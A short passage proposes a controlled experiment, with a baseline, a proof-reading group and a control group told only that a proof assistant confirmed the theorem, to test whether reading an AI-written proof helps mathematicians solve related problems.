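To test whether an AI-written proof teaches its readers anything, a tester could first give mathematicians related problems to set a baseline. One group would then study the proof, while a control group would be told only that a proof assistant had confirmed the theorem. The control group needs this information because knowing that a statement is true can help someone solve related problems. Both groups would then get new tasks, such as proving a variation of the theorem or finding which step fails when one assumption is removed. If the group that read the proof did no better, its members would still have good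 reason to believe the theorem, but there would be no sign that they could use the ideas in its proof.
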